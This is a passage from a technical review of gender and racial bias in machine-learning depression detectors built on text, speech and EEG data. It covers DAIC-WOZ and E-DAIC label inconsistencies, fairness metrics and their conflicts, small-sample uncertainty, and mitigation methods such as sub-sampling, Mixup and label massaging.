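# Fairness and demographic bias in machine-learning detection of depression from text, speech and brain signals

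## How a depression detector is built and where bias can enter

Depression is a common mental disorder. People with it feel low or lose interest in most things for weeks or longer, and many also sleep badly, tire easily and find it hard to concentrate. Doctors diagnose it through interviews and questionnaires because no blood test exists. Research cited in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning* (Danylenko and Unold, 2025) found that general practitioners failed to recognise about half of their depressed patients at any given consultation, and 20% remained unrecognised after six months.

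For more than a decade, researchers have looked for signs of depression in what people write, how they speak and move, and recordings of their brain activity. A depression detector is a machine-learning model that takes these data and outputs "depressed" or "not depressed", or a severity score. The model flags a person when it outputs "depressed", whether or not that is correct. A model can be reasonably accurate on average and still make errors far more often for one sex, one age group or the speakers of one dialect than for others.

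Developers build depression detectors in much the same way whether the signal is text, speech or brain activity. They recruit people, record them, label each person, turn the recordings into numbers, fit a model to those numbers, choose a threshold above which the model flags someone, and test the result on new people. Holm (2024), in *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health*, argues that developers make value judgements throughout this process, so the output should not be called objective in the sense of being free of human choices. Each step can also disadvantage a group in its own way.

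### People and recordings

Recruitment determines whose data the model can learn from. Holm imagines a team with a fixed budget for which data on men is more expensive than data on women. Collecting equal numbers would leave the team with a smaller dataset. Collecting more data on women may raise overall accuracy, but women would get the benefit. Real datasets can lack a group entirely. In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) examined two collections of tweets used to train detectors, the smaller with 475 depressed users and 475 controls. They compared the make-up of each collection with what US surveys of depression and Twitter use would predict. White users were over-represented, Hispanic and Latino users were the most under-represented, and the training part of the smaller collection contained no Hispanic or Latino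 men. The researchers had to infer race and gender from the tweets, using classifiers that were right a little over 80% of the time, so the proportions are estimates.

Research on detecting depression from speech and interviews relies heavily on one collection, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), distributed by the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies. According to its web page, *DAIC-WOZ Database*, the collection has 189 interviews lasting 7 to 33 minutes. The participants, members of the general public and US military veterans, talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. A person in another room controlled Ellie, hence "Wizard of Oz", and chose its lines from 191 prompts. Researchers receive the audio, transcripts and facial measurements, but no raw video.

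The extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 participants and adds interviews in which Ellie ran without a human operator. Ringeval, Schuller and colleagues used it for a public competition, described in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (2019). They assigned 163 people to training, 56 to development (tuning the model) and 56 to testing. The test set contains only interviews with the autonomous Ellie, so a model is tested on a different interviewer from the one in much of its training data.

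The interview script can introduce bias. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained models on the interviewer's words alone. On the DAIC-WOZ development set, these models did slightly better than models trained on the participants' words. The interviewer-only models focused on a few prompts, including one asking whether the participant still goes to therapy. Aguirre and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic people in the United States are less likely than White people to receive treatment for depression. A detector that relies on talk of therapy would tend to miss depressed people who have never had it. The label files described in USC ICT's manuals cannot be used to check this by race, because they have a column for gender but none for race or ethnicity.

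Bias can also enter through transcription. E-DAIC's transcripts come from speech-recognition software, and if the software makes more errors on one dialect than another, the detector works from worse text for that group. The size of the problem depends on the recogniser. When Watawana and colleagues transcribed the participants again with a newer one, their transcripts had a word error rate of 15.3% relative to the supplied ones.

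### The label

In DAIC-WOZ the label comes from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with eight questions about symptoms. Participants score each from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more out of 24 counts as depressed. Valstar, Gratch and colleagues (2016) explain in *AVEC 2016* that the PHQ-8 is the nine-question PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts, which was dropped for ethical reasons.

Questionnaire scores can disagree with clinical diagnoses. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026) used data from a German trial that recruited 128 people with depression, diagnosed in a structured clinical interview, and 128 healthy controls. On the PHQ-8, which participants filled in at home before the visit, 31 of the controls scored 10 or more and 20 of the diagnosed people scored below 10. Such errors harm a group when they affect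 it more than others, for example if men report fewer symptoms than equally ill women.

In the Twitter collections that Aguirre and colleagues studied, users counted as depressed if they had posted that they had received a diagnosis. That label requires access to a doctor and willingness to disclose the diagnosis publicly. The controls came from a random pool of other users, which could include depressed people without a diagnosis, and the model would then learn to treat their language as healthy. These mislabeled examples are more common in groups with less access to care.

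### Why papers report different numbers

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) break down DAIC-WOZ by gender in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*. They merged the official training and development sets into one training set of 63 women, 24 of them labelled depressed, and 79 men, 19 of them labelled depressed. The test set has 24 women and 23 men, with seven in each group labelled depressed. The base rate, or share of a group labelled depressed, is therefore 38% for women and 24% for men in the training set, but 29% and 30% in the test set.

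Other papers start from other totals, often without much explanation.

| Participants | What the number covers | Labelled depressed |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | DAIC-WOZ, official training set | 31 |
| 142 | DAIC-WOZ, training and development sets | 43 |
| 180 | DAIC-WOZ without faulty sessions | 55 |
| 189 | DAIC-WOZ, complete | 57 |
| 219 | E-DAIC, training and development sets | 49 |
| 275 | E-DAIC, complete | 66 |

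Part of the variation arises because the organisers of the early competitions withheld the test labels. As a result, Bailey and Plumbley (2020) could break down only the 107 training and 35 development interviews by gender and label in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*.

Faulty recordings also explain some of the differences in how many participants papers report. USC ICT's manual for the files, *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, notes that three transcripts (sessions 451, 458 and 480) lack Ellie's side of the conversation. Papers that report 186 participants have probably dropped these three. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) excludes ten sessions because of interruptions, transcripts out of step with the sound and similar faults. It reports 180 remaining sessions, although 189 minus ten is 179.

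The labels are also inconsistent. Some papers put the cut-off at "10 or more" and others at "more than 10", which matters for anyone who scored exactly 10. Participant 409 did, but the file marks this person as not depressed, an error that *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification* (2024) corrects by hand. The first release seems to have used different labels. The results Valstar and colleagues published in 2016 are consistent only with 7 depressed people among the 35 in the development set and 9 among the 47 in the test set, whereas later papers count 12 and 14.

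E-DAIC has a larger discrepancy. Sadeghi and colleagues count 31 depressed women out of 105 and 35 depressed men out of 169, with one person of unknown sex, but their breakdown by score puts 20 people with 10 points or more in the "not depressed" column. Applying the 10-point cut-off strictly would raise the number of depressed participants from 66 to 86. Watawana and colleagues corrected several such labels before training their models, so studies that did not do so count a different group of participants as depressed, even though the dataset has the same name. The number of files also varies. USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database*, the manual for the extended version, lists 219 participant folders, which matches the training and development sets without the test set.

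### Features, training and threshold

Developers convert each recording into numerical features, such as the pitch of the voice or the energy in each frequency band over time. Many of these features differ between men and women for reasons unrelated to mood. Bailey and Plumbley suspected that the mel-spectrogram, a common picture of sound that spaces frequencies roughly as the ear does, reveals the speaker's sex by bringing out pitch and the shape of the vocal tract. In the official training set, 17 of 44 women and 14 of 63 men are labelled "depressed", so a model that detects the speaker's sex can lower its training error by predicting "depressed" more often for women.

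Balancing the classes does not remove this link. When a dataset has few depressed participants, developers often discard healthy ones at random until both classes are the same size. DepAudioNet, a well-known speech model, was trained this way. Doing this with the 107 training interviews would leave, on average, about 11 healthy women and 20 healthy men alongside the 31 depressed participants. About 61% of the remaining women would then be depressed, compared with 41% of the men.

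One of Hu and colleagues' models, given the speaker's gender along with the sound, flagged women as depressed 2.6 times as often as men, although depression was almost equally common among the women and men in the test set. Their published scores fit one set of counts, in which the model found 5 of the 7 depressed women but only 2 of the 7 depressed men, and wrongly flagged 6 of the 17 healthy women and 2 of the 16 healthy men.

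Most models output a probability, and the developer decides how high it must be before the model flags a person. With a single threshold for everyone, a group whose members receive lower probabilities at the same level of illness will have more missed cases. Developers could set a separate threshold for each group to even out the errors, but Holm points out that a man and a woman with the same estimated risk may then get different results. When depression is more common in one group than in the other, no setting avoids both problems, so someone has to decide which inequality to accept.

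### Testing

A depression detector should be tested on people who were not in its training data. Danylenko and Unold assessed 66 papers that estimate depression severity on DAIC-WOZ and found that only 20 reported results on a held-out test set. At least six had leakage, meaning that data from the same person appeared in both training and evaluation. A model can then score well by recognising the speaker rather than signs of depression. When Danylenko and Unold removed leakage from their own experiments, their models predicted severity no better than guessing the average score for everyone. Inflated results can also hide a model's failure on a particular group.

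Even a clean test is a poor measure of differences between groups when the groups are tiny. The DAIC-WOZ test set has seven depressed women, so one correct answer more or less moves their true positive rate (the share of depressed people whom the model flags) by 14 percentage points. Hu and colleagues' model found five depressed women and two depressed men. If it were equally good at finding both, and found seven people in all, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about 29% of the time. In *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, Estevez, Ortega and colleagues (2026) divided an E-DAIC test set by age and sex into groups of 6 to 17 people, depressed and healthy together. They warn that the differences they found between groups may come from poor statistics.

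### Who uses detectors

Aguirre and colleagues wrote in 2021 that surveillance companies had already deployed computational methods for monitoring mental health, and named Bark, a US firm that monitors children's online activity. They also wrote that dashboards built on such methods were gradually reaching patients and clinicians. They tested only classifiers they had trained themselves, so they give no error rates for Bark's system, by group or overall. Use in general practice was further off, and in 2024 Holm treated a depression algorithm for that setting as a hypothetical but not unrealistic case.

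The research benchmarks are a poor guide to commercial systems. USC ICT shares DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC only with academics and other non-profit researchers because of the terms of participants' consent. Bailey and Plumbley, Hu and colleagues, and Estevez and colleagues all report results by gender for models that university teams built or rebuilt. These results are evidence that common methods can produce gaps between groups, but only the developer, or an auditor with access, could measure the gap in a product that a school or clinic buys.

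### What the errors cost

A missed case leaves a depressed person without the assessment that might have led to treatment. A doctor who was unsure may also take the negative result as reassurance and stop asking about depression. The risk is most serious for people with suicidal thoughts, and a model trained on PHQ-8 labels learns from a questionnaire that has no question about them.

A false alarm worries a healthy person, wastes their time and perhaps leads to treatment they do not need. In a clinic, an interview can correct the mistake. Children who are monitored have less protection, because a parent or school may hear of a supposed illness that the child never mentioned, and the child may have no chance to dispute it. Aguirre and colleagues warn that people could use mental health information to target individuals.

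Estevez and colleagues put both errors into one formula for the expected cost of a detector:

expected cost = (cost of a missed case × share of people who are depressed × share of them missed) + (cost of a false alarm × share of people who are healthy × share of them flagged)

People must decide how much weight to give missed cases and false alarms. Estevez and colleagues weighted them equally when they compared men and women, but recommend that real deployments give missed cases more weight. These weights also determine the threshold for flagging someone. If a model's probabilities are accurate, the expected weighted error is lowest when it flags everyone whose probability of depression exceeds the false-alarm weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Equal weights give a threshold of 50%. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 20%.

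A lower threshold finds more depressed people but also flags more healthy ones, who are far more numerous outside the benchmarks. Hu and colleagues' model flagged 15 people in the test set, of whom 7 were depressed. Aguirre and colleagues cite an estimate that 8.1% of American adults have major depression at any given time. If the model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 41 depressed people and 223 healthy ones among 1,000 American adults, so roughly five flags in six would be wrong. In the test set, women had six of the eight false alarms and men had five of the seven missed cases, so lowering the threshold for everyone to find the missed men would probably add to the false alarms among women.

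## Measuring gaps between groups

Hu and colleagues' model missed mostly men and falsely flagged mostly women. Researchers have at least six measures for such gaps, and the same model can pass on one and fail badly on another. All six start from four counts for each group: depressed people the model flags (true positives), depressed people it misses (false negatives), healthy people it flags (false positives) and healthy people it does not flag (true negatives). "Healthy" means labelled not depressed. The measures treat the labels as correct, so any error in a questionnaire carries over into them.

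### Six measures

Statistical parity holds when the model flags the same share of every group:

share flagged = (true positives + false positives) / everyone in the group

Demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same percentage of people in each group, matters to someone who wants to know whether being a woman or a man changes their chance of being flagged, whatever their health. An auditor can check it without any diagnoses, because it only requires counting the people flagged in each group. But it is a weak guarantee. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a model could select the right people in one group and the wrong people in another and still pass. A perfect model also fails whenever the groups have different rates of depression. Kwok, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression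 Detection Using EEG Data*, tested models on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In one dataset, 13 of 21 women and 17 of 37 men had depression, so a perfect detector would flag women 1.35 times as often as men. A model with 98.5% accuracy had a ratio of 1.32, which the paper marks as outside the fair range.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that use the label:

TPR = true positives / all depressed people in the group

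FPR = false positives / all healthy people in the group

Equal opportunity holds when the true positive rate is the same in every group, so that a depressed man is as likely to be detected as a depressed woman. Equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate, so that healthy people in one group are no more likely to be wrongly flagged as depressed than those in another. A perfect detector would satisfy both conditions.

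Equal accuracy compares how often the model is right:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / everyone in the group

A group's accuracy measures how often the detector is right about people in that group, but it doesn't distinguish missed cases of depression from false alarms. Two groups can therefore have the same accuracy even if all the errors in one are missed cases and all the errors in the other are false alarms.

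Precision matters to a person who has just been flagged, and to the doctor who reads the result:

precision = true positives / everyone flagged in the group

If a model's precision is 0.7 for women and 0.5 for men, a woman it flags has a 70% chance of having depression, while a man it flags has a 50% chance. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal precision across groups "predictive parity".

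Normalised expected cost (NEC) builds on the expected cost described in the previous section. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends dividing that cost by the cost of the best detector that never looks at the person and gives everyone the same answer:

NEC = [miss cost × base rate × (1 − TPR) + false-alarm cost × (1 − base rate) × FPR] / the smaller of [miss cost × base rate] and [false-alarm cost × (1 − base rate)]

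The two terms in the denominator are the costs of flagging nobody and of flagging everybody. An NEC of 0 is perfect, and 1 means that the model does no better than giving everyone the same answer. Above 1, users would do better to discard the model, or at least to move its threshold. Computing the NEC for each group shows whether the detector is useful for that group.

The counts that fit Hu and colleagues' published scores give these results on the DAIC-WOZ test set, with both kinds of error costing the same:

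| Quantity | Women | Men | Difference | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 11/24 = 0.46 | 4/23 = 0.17 | 0.28 | 2.64 |
| TPR | 5/7 = 0.71 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 0.43 | 2.50 |
| FPR | 6/17 = 0.35 | 2/16 = 0.13 | 0.23 | 2.82 |
| Accuracy | 16/24 = 0.67 | 16/23 = 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 5/11 = 0.45 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| NEC | 8/7 = 1.14 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.14 |

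A paper that reported only accuracy and precision could call this model fair, even though it detects only two in seven depressed men. Judged by NEC, the model is no better than calling everyone healthy, for either gender, but that result depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025), a fairness study of voice-disorder detection, weights a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm. With those weights, the model's NEC becomes 0.71 for women and 1.06 for men, so women go from being the worse-served group to the better-served one.

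*Beyond Global Metrics* also recommends averaging the NEC over demographic groups, because figures for the whole sample can mislead when base rates differ. For example, a detector that flags every woman and no man in the merged DAIC-WOZ training data would find 24 of the 43 depressed people and correctly leave 60 of the 99 healthy people unflagged. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.58, better than chance, even though it uses only gender. Within each gender, its balanced accuracy would be exactly 0.5.

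### Ratios, differences and the 0.80–1.20 band

Researchers report a gap either as a difference, where 0 is ideal, or as a ratio, where 1 is ideal. The choice matters most when the rates are low. If a model flags 10% of women and 5% of men, the difference of 5 percentage points looks small, but the ratio is 2. At 90% and 85%, the difference is the same, but the ratio is 1.06.

Many papers on depression detection treat a ratio between 0.80 and 1.20 as acceptable. Kwok and colleagues and *U-Fair* (Cheong, Bangar and colleagues, 2025) both use this band and credit it to a 2022 study by Zanna and colleagues. It resembles the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which compares how often employers select people from different groups. Hardt and colleagues describe the legal version as one-sided, requiring the disadvantaged group's rate to be at least 80% of the other's.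 The depression papers apply the band in both directions, and to TPRs, FPRs and accuracies as well as to the share flagged. The band does not establish how large a gap in missed cases is tolerable in a clinic.

The 0.80–1.20 band can also give different results for the same gap, depending on which group is in the numerator. A ratio between 1.20 and 1.25 fails, but its reciprocal, between 0.80 and 0.83, passes. Kwok and colleagues always put the smaller group in the numerator, which means women in two of their datasets and men in the third. Readers have to check which group is in the numerator before comparing ratios across tables.

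### The same name for different calculations

Papers sometimes use the same name for different things. For "equal accuracy", Hu and colleagues report the absolute difference, so 0 is ideal, while Kwok and colleagues report a ratio, so 1 is ideal. Hu and colleagues use "disparate impact" to mean a ratio of flagging rates, while Chouldechova uses it to mean the unintended harm that a policy does to one group.

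Equalised odds causes the most trouble. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) defines it as 1 minus the absolute difference between two groups' true positive rates (TPRs). That is a score for equal opportunity, and it ignores false alarms. In one of the paper's tests, a language model was given three example interviews and told to treat everyone equally. Its TPR was 0.76 for both men and women, so its "equalized odds" score was a perfect 1.00. But the balanced accuracies in the same table, 0.69 for men and 0.77 for women, imply that the model flagged about 38% of healthy men and 22% of healthy women as depressed, which clearly violates equalised odds as Hardt and colleagues define it.

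Kwok and colleagues' formula for equalised odds has two cases, one for depressed people and one for healthy people, but their tables give a single number. For one model, that number is infinite while the equal-opportunity ratio is 1.001. After data augmentation, the two values are 0.000 and 1.013. Only the ratio of false-positive rates (FPR) fits the infinite and zero values. It is infinite when the model makes no false positives in the denominator group, and zero when it makes none in the numerator group. The model was right more than 99% of the time, so a handful of errors moved the fairness score from one extreme to the other. Cheong and colleagues also report one number for a formula with two cases, and on E-DAIC it reaches 8.21. A difference in FPR would stay readable in all these cases.

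A bad model can get a high fairness score even when the score is calculated correctly. A detector that flags everyone satisfies equalised odds, as Hardt and colleagues note, because its true-positive and false-positive rates are 1 in every group. One of Junias and colleagues' training methods came close to this, with true-positive rates of 0.98 to 1.00 for Black, Hispanic and White participants and fairness scores of 0.98 or higher, but balanced accuracies of only 0.57 to 0.58. These figures imply that the model flagged about 84% of the healthy people in each group. Fairness scores therefore mean little without each group's error rates.

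### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 for both women and men. It satisfies equalised odds and has equal accuracy for both groups. In the merged DAIC-WOZ training data, where the base rate of depression is higher for women, it would flag 42.9% of women and 34.4% of men. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.24, which is outside the 0.80–1.20 band, but the inverse ratio is 0.803, which is inside it. Precision would be 0.71 for women and 0.56 for men. Even though the error rates are equal, a flag is weaker evidence of depression for a man because depression is less common among men in these data.

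The outcome changes with the population, even though the detector stays the same:

| Population | Base rate, women / men | Share flagged, women / men | Ratio | Precision, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ training data | 38.1% / 24.1% | 42.9% / 34.4% | 1.24 | 0.71 / 0.56 |
| DAIC-WOZ test set | 29.2% / 30.4% | 37.5% / 38.3% | 0.98 | 0.62 / 0.64 |
| General population (illustration) | 10.8% / 5.4% | 26.5% / 23.2% | 1.14 | 0.33 / 0.19 |

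The last row assumes that 8.1% of adults are depressed, as in the US estimate mentioned earlier, and that the rate is twice as high among women as among men, a ratio that Hu and colleagues cite. The conflict doesn't show up in the official test set because its base rates happen to be almost equal. In the general population most flags are false alarms, so the detector flags men and women at similar rates and passes the usual test of statistical parity, but its precision for men is little more than half that for women.

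Changing the detector to close one gap between groups opens another. To give men the same precision as women while keeping the TPR at 0.8, a developer working with the training data would have to cut the men's FPR from 0.20 to 0.10. Healthy women would then be twice as likely as healthy men to get a false alarm. Raising the men's TPR instead would not work, because it would have to exceed 1. To flag men as often as women at the same TPR, the developer would have to raise the men's FPR to 0.31, which would flag about seven more healthy men out of 60.

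The general result came out of a dispute over criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that precision was equal for the two groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right, using an equation that links the quantities within any group:

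FPR = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If a detector has the same precision for two groups with different base rates, it cannot also have the same TPR and FPR for both, except in extreme cases such as when it makes no false alarms. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so equal precision would have made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

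Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about probability scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They set three requirements. The scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in a group who score 30% have the condition. The average score among people who have the condition must be the same in each group, and so must the average among people who do not. All three requirements can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

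The DAIC-WOZ training data show why. Suppose depressed people receive an average score of x and healthy people an average score of y, whatever their gender. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of depressed people in each group. This gives 24x + 39y = 24 for the 24 depressed and 39 healthy women, and 19x + 60y = 19 for the 19 depressed and 60 healthy men. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the detector must give every depressed person a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, either it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

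A developer therefore has to choose which gap to reduce, and the theorems don't settle which. Chouldechova points out that a high-risk rating leads to a harsher penalty in some uses and to extra support in others. The same is true of a depression flag. Equal opportunity matters most in a clinic, where an interview can correct a false alarm, but a gap in the false positive rate is harder to justify when a school monitors its pupils' messages.

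### What seven people can show

Hardt and colleagues define their measures for known probabilities. They set sampling error aside because a sample with reasonably balanced groups and outcomes gives very accurate estimates of the few numbers involved. Depression research rarely has such samples.

Suppose a model identifies five of the seven depressed women and four of the seven depressed men in the DAIC-WOZ test set. The true positive rates (TPRs) are 0.71 and 0.57, a ratio of 1.25, and one person's result puts that ratio outside the usual fairness band. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which work tolerably for small samples, are 0.36 to 0.92 for women and 0.25 to 0.84 for men. These results are compatible with a model that detects depression much better in women, much better in men, or equally well in both. A study would need about 170 depressed people in each group to have an 80% chance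 of detecting a true difference between TPRs of 0.71 and 0.57.

With only seven people in each group, even a large gap may be due to chance. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide. Its result is significant at the usual 5% level only when the model finds at least five more people in one group than in the other, for example six women and one man. The test would usually miss a true gap of 30 percentage points.

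The measures also use different numbers of people. The share flagged is based on all 47 people in the test set, and the TPR on only the 14 who are depressed. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a test that accounts for group size. If every relevant count is at least 30, it uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it first treats all possible rates as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the observed counts and draws thousands of plausible values for the gap. It reports a violation if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero. For Hu and colleagues' model, this calculation gives an interval of about 1 to 50 percentage points for the gap in the share flagged, with women flagged more often, which is just enough to count as a violation. The interval for the TPR gap runs from about −10 to 71 points and includes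 zero. The evidence is therefore weaker for the TPR gap, which matters more to depressed men.

### Bootstrap intervals and repeated runs

Many researchers use the bootstrap to show uncertainty. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the measure. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains 95% of the results. This works well with plenty of data. On the Adult dataset, a large collection of US census records, *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports an interval for the ratio of the two groups' rates of 0.349 to 0.385 with the bootstrap and 0.349 to 0.384 with a theoretical formula.

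When a group includes only seven people with depression, the bootstrap can only resample those seven. If the model detected all of them, every resample gives a true positive rate (TPR) of 1.00 and the interval has no width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0.65 to 1.00. If the model detected five, the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.43 to 1.00, although a model that missed two people cannot have an underlying TPR of 1.00. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples.

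The usual bootstrap also keeps the trained model fixed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of early-warning systems run by vendors, gives intervals based on 5,000 resamples and states that they cover uncertainty in the evaluation but not variation from retraining. Retraining a neural network from different random starting values can change its errors, so a gap found in one training run may disappear in the next.

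Training a model ten or twenty times and reporting the average and spread of the results shows whether a gap between groups depends on random variation in training. If the test people are the same each time, the spread doesn't show how the model would treat other people. Estevez and colleagues trained their models with ten random seeds and tested them on one fixed set. For the six women in the youngest age group, their best model had a normalized expected cost (NEC) of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.00. If both kinds of error count equally, an NEC of 0.67 in a group of six means that the model made two errors, while giving everyone the same answer would have produced three. One more error would have raised the NEC to 1.00, so the zero spread doesn't mean the estimate is precise.

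Significance tests across runs are even more misleading. In one experiment, Junias and colleagues drew 19 depressed people of each gender and repeated the procedure ten times. The average TPR was 0.73 for men and 0.82 for women, a gap of fewer than two people out of 19, yet a t-test across the ten runs gave t = −95 and p < 0.001. The test treats the runs as independent evidence, so a researcher could make almost any stable gap "significant" by running the program more often. The result means that this training method reliably favours women among these participants, but it is unknown whether it would do so among others.

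Detecting gaps reliably requires testing more people. Cross-validation helps a little. The researcher splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until everyone has been tested once. The evaluation then covers every depressed person in the dataset, but its result is harder to interpret because it combines five slightly different models. Even so, a study that tested every depressed person in E-DAIC would need a gap of about 33 percentage points between women's and men's true positive rates to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

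### Race and gender together

A model may do well for women overall and for Black participants overall but badly for Black women. Checking for this means dividing the data by several characteristics at once, which leaves fewer people in each group. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) shows mathematically that the confidence interval around a bias estimate widens as the total sample or the smaller group's share of it shrinks.

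DAIC-WOZ has too few depressed participants in some racial groups to measure gaps reliably, even before the groups are divided by gender. Junias and colleagues, who obtained data on race from one of the dataset's creators, counted three depressed people among 28 Hispanic participants. Their model's true-positive rate for this group was 0.00 before they tried to reduce bias and 1.00 after they applied one of the methods. This is the largest possible improvement, yet the Wilson intervals overlap, running from 0 to 0.56 for zero out of three and from 0.44 to 1.00 for three out of three. If the three are also divided by gender, either the women or the men include at most one depressed person.

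Ferrara and colleagues calculate the group size below which no result could count as evidence of unequal treatment. If a model flags 10% of all people but nobody in a particular group, that group needs at least 35 members for the gap to be statistically significant. More groups also mean more comparisons. Three racial groups and two genders combine into six groups, which form 15 pairs, and if a researcher tests each pair at the 5% level, one may well look unequal by chance.

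Multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population is one way to reduce the noise from small groups, because they then count for less. Ferrara and colleagues quote the objection that this can hide severe unfairness towards the people the analysis should protect. Their own test has a related weakness. A group too small to produce a significant result will always pass, so finding no significant gap among a dozen people leaves it unknown whether a gap exists. Detecting a 14-point gap in each of six groups would take about 1,000 depressed participants, and E-DAIC has only 66.

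## How the mitigation methods work

A mitigation method changes the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's outputs to shrink a gap between groups. Most methods target the link between group and label that a model can learn when depression rates differ between groups. In the merged DAIC-WOZ training set, for example, 24 of 63 women and 19 of 79 men are depressed. These 142 people fall into four cells (depressed women, healthy women, depressed men and healthy men), and several methods change the balance between the cells.

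### Changing the data before training

Sub-sampling randomly discards people until every combination of gender and diagnosis has as many people as the smallest one. Bailey and Plumbley cut each group in the official training set to 14 people, which kept 56 of 107. Hu and colleagues cut each group in the merged set to 19, which kept 76 of 142 and discarded 41 healthy men, 20 healthy women and 5 depressed women. Half of each gender is then depressed, so gender no longer predicts the label, but the model learns from about half the people. A developer who wanted only equal base rates could discard far fewer. Removing 29 healthy men from the merged set would leave 113 people, and 19 of the 50 remaining men (38%) would be depressed, the same rate as for the women. Sub-sampling to equal groups also makes the model overestimate risk in a population where one adult in twelve is depressed, because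 half the people in its training data are.

Mixup adds examples instead of removing them. The developer picks two recordings, i and j, and blends them with a random weight λ between 0 and 1:

new features = λ × features of i + (1 − λ) × features of j

new label = λ × label of i + (1 − λ) × label of j

Kwok and colleagues blend pairs of recordings from the smaller gender until there are as many women as men. A blend of 70% of a depressed woman's recording and 30% of a healthy woman's gets the label 0.7. They draw the blending weight λ from a Beta distribution with parameter 0.4, which favours values near 0 and 1, so in nearly half the draws one recording supplies more than 90% of the blend. Balancing the numbers of women and men does not equalise their rates of depression. If the developer picks the pairs at random, the new recordings have the same rate of depression as the original women's,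 so gender remains correlated with the label.

Hu and colleagues tested a form of Mixup that works on features inside the model. The network condenses each recording into 64 or 256 numbers, and the method blends those numbers for two people from the same cell, such as two depressed men, so the label does not change. They draw the blending weight λ from "Beta(0, 1)", which is not a valid distribution because both parameters must be above zero. They may have meant a uniform draw between 0 and 1. Bringing every cell up to 60, the size of the largest, would take 98 blends, 41 of them made from the same 19 depressed men. The method assumes that a blend of two real people represents a plausible third person, and it cannot add a form of depression that none of the 19 showed.

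"Massaging" changes labels. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe it for data such as hiring records, where past decisions favoured one group. The developer trains a provisional model, ranks everyone by score and then swaps labels in pairs. The highest-scoring "no" in the disadvantaged group becomes a "yes", and the lowest-scoring "yes" in the favoured group becomes a "no". The number of pairs is:

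pairs = gap in base rates × size of one group × size of the other / everyone

Kwok and colleagues apply this to depression by treating "depressed" as the favourable label. With the DAIC-WOZ counts, the formula gives 0.140 × 63 × 79 / 142 = 4.9, which rounds up to 5. The developer would relabel five depressed women as healthy and five healthy men as depressed. That would leave 19 of 63 women and 24 of 79 men labelled depressed, about 30% of each group.

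Massaging treats the gap in base rates as an error in the labels. That is reasonable when the labels are a biased employer's hiring decisions. It may be partly true for depression if men under-report their symptoms, but if women really are ill more often, the method trains the model to classify some ill women as healthy. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) found that massaging removed discrimination imprecisely at many acceptance rates and sometimes overshot, so that the other group was disadvantaged.

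Removing the features tied to gender is the most obvious remedy, and often a weak one. Kamiran and Calders found that deleting the sensitive column does not always remove the discrimination, because other columns carry the same information. They call this the redlining effect, and their fuller version of the method, "suppression", also deletes the columns most correlated with the sensitive one. A voice recording has no gender column to delete, because the speaker's sex affects the whole signal. Bailey and Plumbley describe an alternative from earlier work, which rescales each feature separately for women and men:

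new feature = (feature − average for the speaker's gender) / standard deviation for the speaker's gender

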